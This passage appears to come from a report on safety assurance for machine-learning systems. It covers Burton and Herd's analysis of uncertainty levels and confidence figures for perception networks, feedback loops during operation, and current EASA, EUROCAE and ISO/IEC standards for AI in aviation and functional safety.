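Burton and Herd apply the method to a network that recognises pedestrians. Their analysis of its out-of-distribution detector shows how doubts about one part of an argument can lead to doubts about another.

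| Point of doubt | Problem with the detector | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Nobody has fully defined what counts as a pedestrian, so "unlike the training data" is also hard to define | Require the network to detect all obstacles, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations |
| Evidence | Out-of-distribution inputs are rare and poorly defined, so it is hard to measure how many the detector catches | Run dedicated tests, including some with synthetic and altered images |
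| Inference | It is unclear how much such inputs contribute to the overall error rate | Test whether they cause errors, and estimate how often they occur |

The first remedy changes the requirement instead of the detector. A car that brakes for any obstacle in its path doesn't need a complete definition of a pedestrian, although it may brake for harmless objects. The entries are illustrative judgements by Burton and Herd, so other assessors could reach different conclusions about the same network.

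### From measurable variance to unknown structure

Some of these doubts are easier to quantify than others. Burton and Herd sort them using a scale by the economist Sheila Dow (2012). The first four levels of the scale are as follows.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | How it can be expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a random process | A network with a true error rate of one in 200,000 makes three errors in 600,000 signs on average, but may make none or six | Variance |
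| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports the claim | No errors in 600,000 signs support the limit at 95% confidence | Probability or confidence interval |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The test signs may not include the conditions that cause errors | Subjective probabilities or belief functions |
| 4 | How the system and its environment work | Nobody knows which features of signs and junctions cause errors | Description, or at most a ranking |

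Numbers are enough at the first two levels because the calculation takes the possible outcomes and the process that produces them as given. Doubling the test to 1.2 million signs, again without an error, lowers the bound to one in 400,000. But if both halves come from the same summer recordings, the level 3 doubt about winter doesn't shrink. Collecting pictures of snow specifically would reduce it. At level 4, the developers don't know what to look for, so they depend on outside knowledge, such as accident reports or engineers who have seen other systems fail.

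Each number also rests on assumptions from the levels above it. A confidence interval is valid only if the sample is random, and claiming that it is random requires some knowledge of how signs and weather vary. Assessors could keep questioning the basis of each assumption forever, which Burton and Herd, quoting Williamson (2014), call an "uncertainty escalator". Formal verification has the same difficulty, because the choice of images to verify depends on judgements at levels 3 and 4.

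Burton and Herd also rate the uncertainty at each level on a four-point scale: certainty, mild uncertainty, severe uncertainty and ignorance. Under mild uncertainty, assessors know enough to make a precise judgement, such as a correct probability, while under severe uncertainty they can make only a partial or imprecise one. An argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is only mild at all four levels.

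This standard is very hard to meet on open roads, since Burton and Herd hold that reliable numbers are impossible at level 4. It is more realistic for narrow tasks. In 2021, Burton and colleagues built a safety argument for a simple function, using properties of the model and its environment that they could determine with high certainty. Burton and Herd consider that argument convincing. Camera-based obstacle detection in a city uses a much larger network and operates in an environment that nobody can fully describe. Burton and Herd accept that such functions may need tighter operating restrictions to offset the remaining doubt.

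### A single confidence figure

The decision to release a car is yes or no, so several researchers have tried to combine all the doubts into one number. Burton and Herd list three approaches.

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each part of the argument. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in the context, 95% in the evidence and 90% in the inference. If these judgements are independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.90. The range widens quickly as arguments get longer. For 20 parts at 95% each, the probability is 0.36 if the judgements are independent, but without that assumption it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. A low probability doesn't show that the network is unsafe, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it is flawed.

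Belief functions let assessors leave part of their belief unassigned. An assessor might assign 0.7 to "the labels are accurate enough" and 0.1 to the opposite, and leave 0.2 unassigned for lack of information. With an ordinary probability, the assessor would have to divide the 0.2 between the two. If two independent audits each give the claim a support of 0.7 and leave 0.3 unassigned, the standard rule for combining them gives a support of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. But if both auditors followed the same faulty instructions, the second audit adds little, and 0.91 is too high.

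Eliminative induction starts from a list of reasons why the claim could be false. If developers have listed ten and ruled out eight, they write their confidence as 8|10, which is a count and not a probability of 80%. When a reviewer thinks of another reason, the figure drops to 8|11 until the developers rule it out. Counting this way encourages people to look for weaknesses, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one.

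Burton and Herd object that these approaches need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but that such values are themselves uncertain and subjective. An assessor chose the 90% for the inference rather than taking it from a test report, yet the result calculated from it looks like a measurement. Eliminative induction also depends on judgement about which doubts to list and when to count one as resolved. A manufacturer that needs a confidence of 0.9 could also adjust the inputs until the calculation produces it.

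One defence of these methods is that an official who approves a car on a written argument without numbers has also judged the remaining doubts to be small enough, but hasn't said how small. With numbers, a second assessor can dispute a particular input and see how much it matters. The numbers also show where further work would help most. In the Bayesian example, raising confidence in the evidence from 95% to 99% increases the total from 0.81 to 0.85, whereas raising confidence in the inference from 90% to 99% increases it to 0.89.

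Developers can also replace some of the opinions with data, such as a measured rate of labelling errors, or use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs fewer opinions.

The defence justifies using a confidence figure to compare two versions of an argument or to find an argument's weakest part, provided the same assessors supply the inputs. It doesn't justify treating 0.81 as the probability that the claim is true or as a pass mark. Assessors have the least basis for assigning numbers to the level 3 and level 4 doubts that matter most for a network on open roads.

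### Keeping the argument up to date

Burton and Herd prefer to strengthen the argument in two loops. In the first, during development, engineers repeatedly collect data, train and test the network, and analyse which errors could violate a safety requirement and why. In the second, if the evidence still falls short, they renegotiate the requirement with the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team might add a laser scanner and then accept a higher error rate from the camera network.

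The other loop begins when the car is in use. Observations that confirm the assumptions can justify looser operating restrictions once the developers have reviewed the argument again. If observations contradict an assumption, the manufacturer may have to restrict the function or withdraw it until a new argument is ready. For example, an argument that relied on a car recognising closed freeway lanes would have lost its support when the first Waymo car drove into a construction zone.

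Lee and colleagues see a further problem with systems built on someone else's large language model. A traditional safety case assumes that the approved design stays fixed, but the supplier may update the model outside the system owner's control. They also note that many AI systems have no reliable right answers to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than an existing one, which may itself never have passed a formal assessment. Lee and colleagues propose connecting safety claims to continuously updated measurements. This can reveal a change quickly, but only in what somebody chose to measure.

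### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about how developers trained and verified a model. Methods written for conventional software do not cover this. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for this evidence and lists the uncertainties of machine learning among the main challenges. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance.

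In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions that an authority could ask a developer. They cover all three points of doubt, including the boundaries of the operational domain, how developers selected and labelled the data, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, an AI tool that labels test images may not need its own qualification if people independently check all its output, but it does need one if developers rely on its labels unchecked for a safety-related task.

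EASA started turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It had not appeared by September 2026. In June, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present.

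Manufacturers will also need an agreed way to produce the evidence. A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has been developing one since 2019. Its main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a process standard, so it is mainly about how developers should work. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page later gave a target of 31 December.

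### Standards on uncertainty and functional safety

Two documents deal specifically with uncertainty quantification. The German specification, DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), has separate clauses on statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence. One informative annex explains aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and another applies an uncertainty wrapper to traffic signs.

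The planned structure of ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024), closely matches that of the German document. The IEC proposal argues that training data often can't represent the whole intended domain, that good uncertainty estimates can improve monitoring in operation, and that users need "objectively verifiable criteria". According to its entry at the German standards institute, the project belongs to a joint working group on functional safety, so it is probably being written with safety-critical systems in mind.

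ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI's errors, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It discusses how to derive acceptance criteria but doesn't prescribe a single method. ISO/IEC is now developing a specification, TS 22440, for the same three uses. DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems Part 1* (2025) describes requirements that developers should use together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 is to contain guidance, and ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026) is to contain examples.

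| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies still pending in September, according to AVweb |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Registered as a new project on 6 August 2024, according to ISO/IEC |
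| DIN SPEC 92005 | Published in March 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |

The published scopes and summaries of these documents mention no numerical limit on epistemic uncertainty. A general limit would be hard to justify because the estimate depends on the method and its settings, such as the starting weights of an ensemble, so the same limit could be strict for one manufacturer and meaningless for another. A limit on dangerous errors means the same for both, and each manufacturer can use labelled data to show how well its own uncertainty estimate helps to meet that limit.
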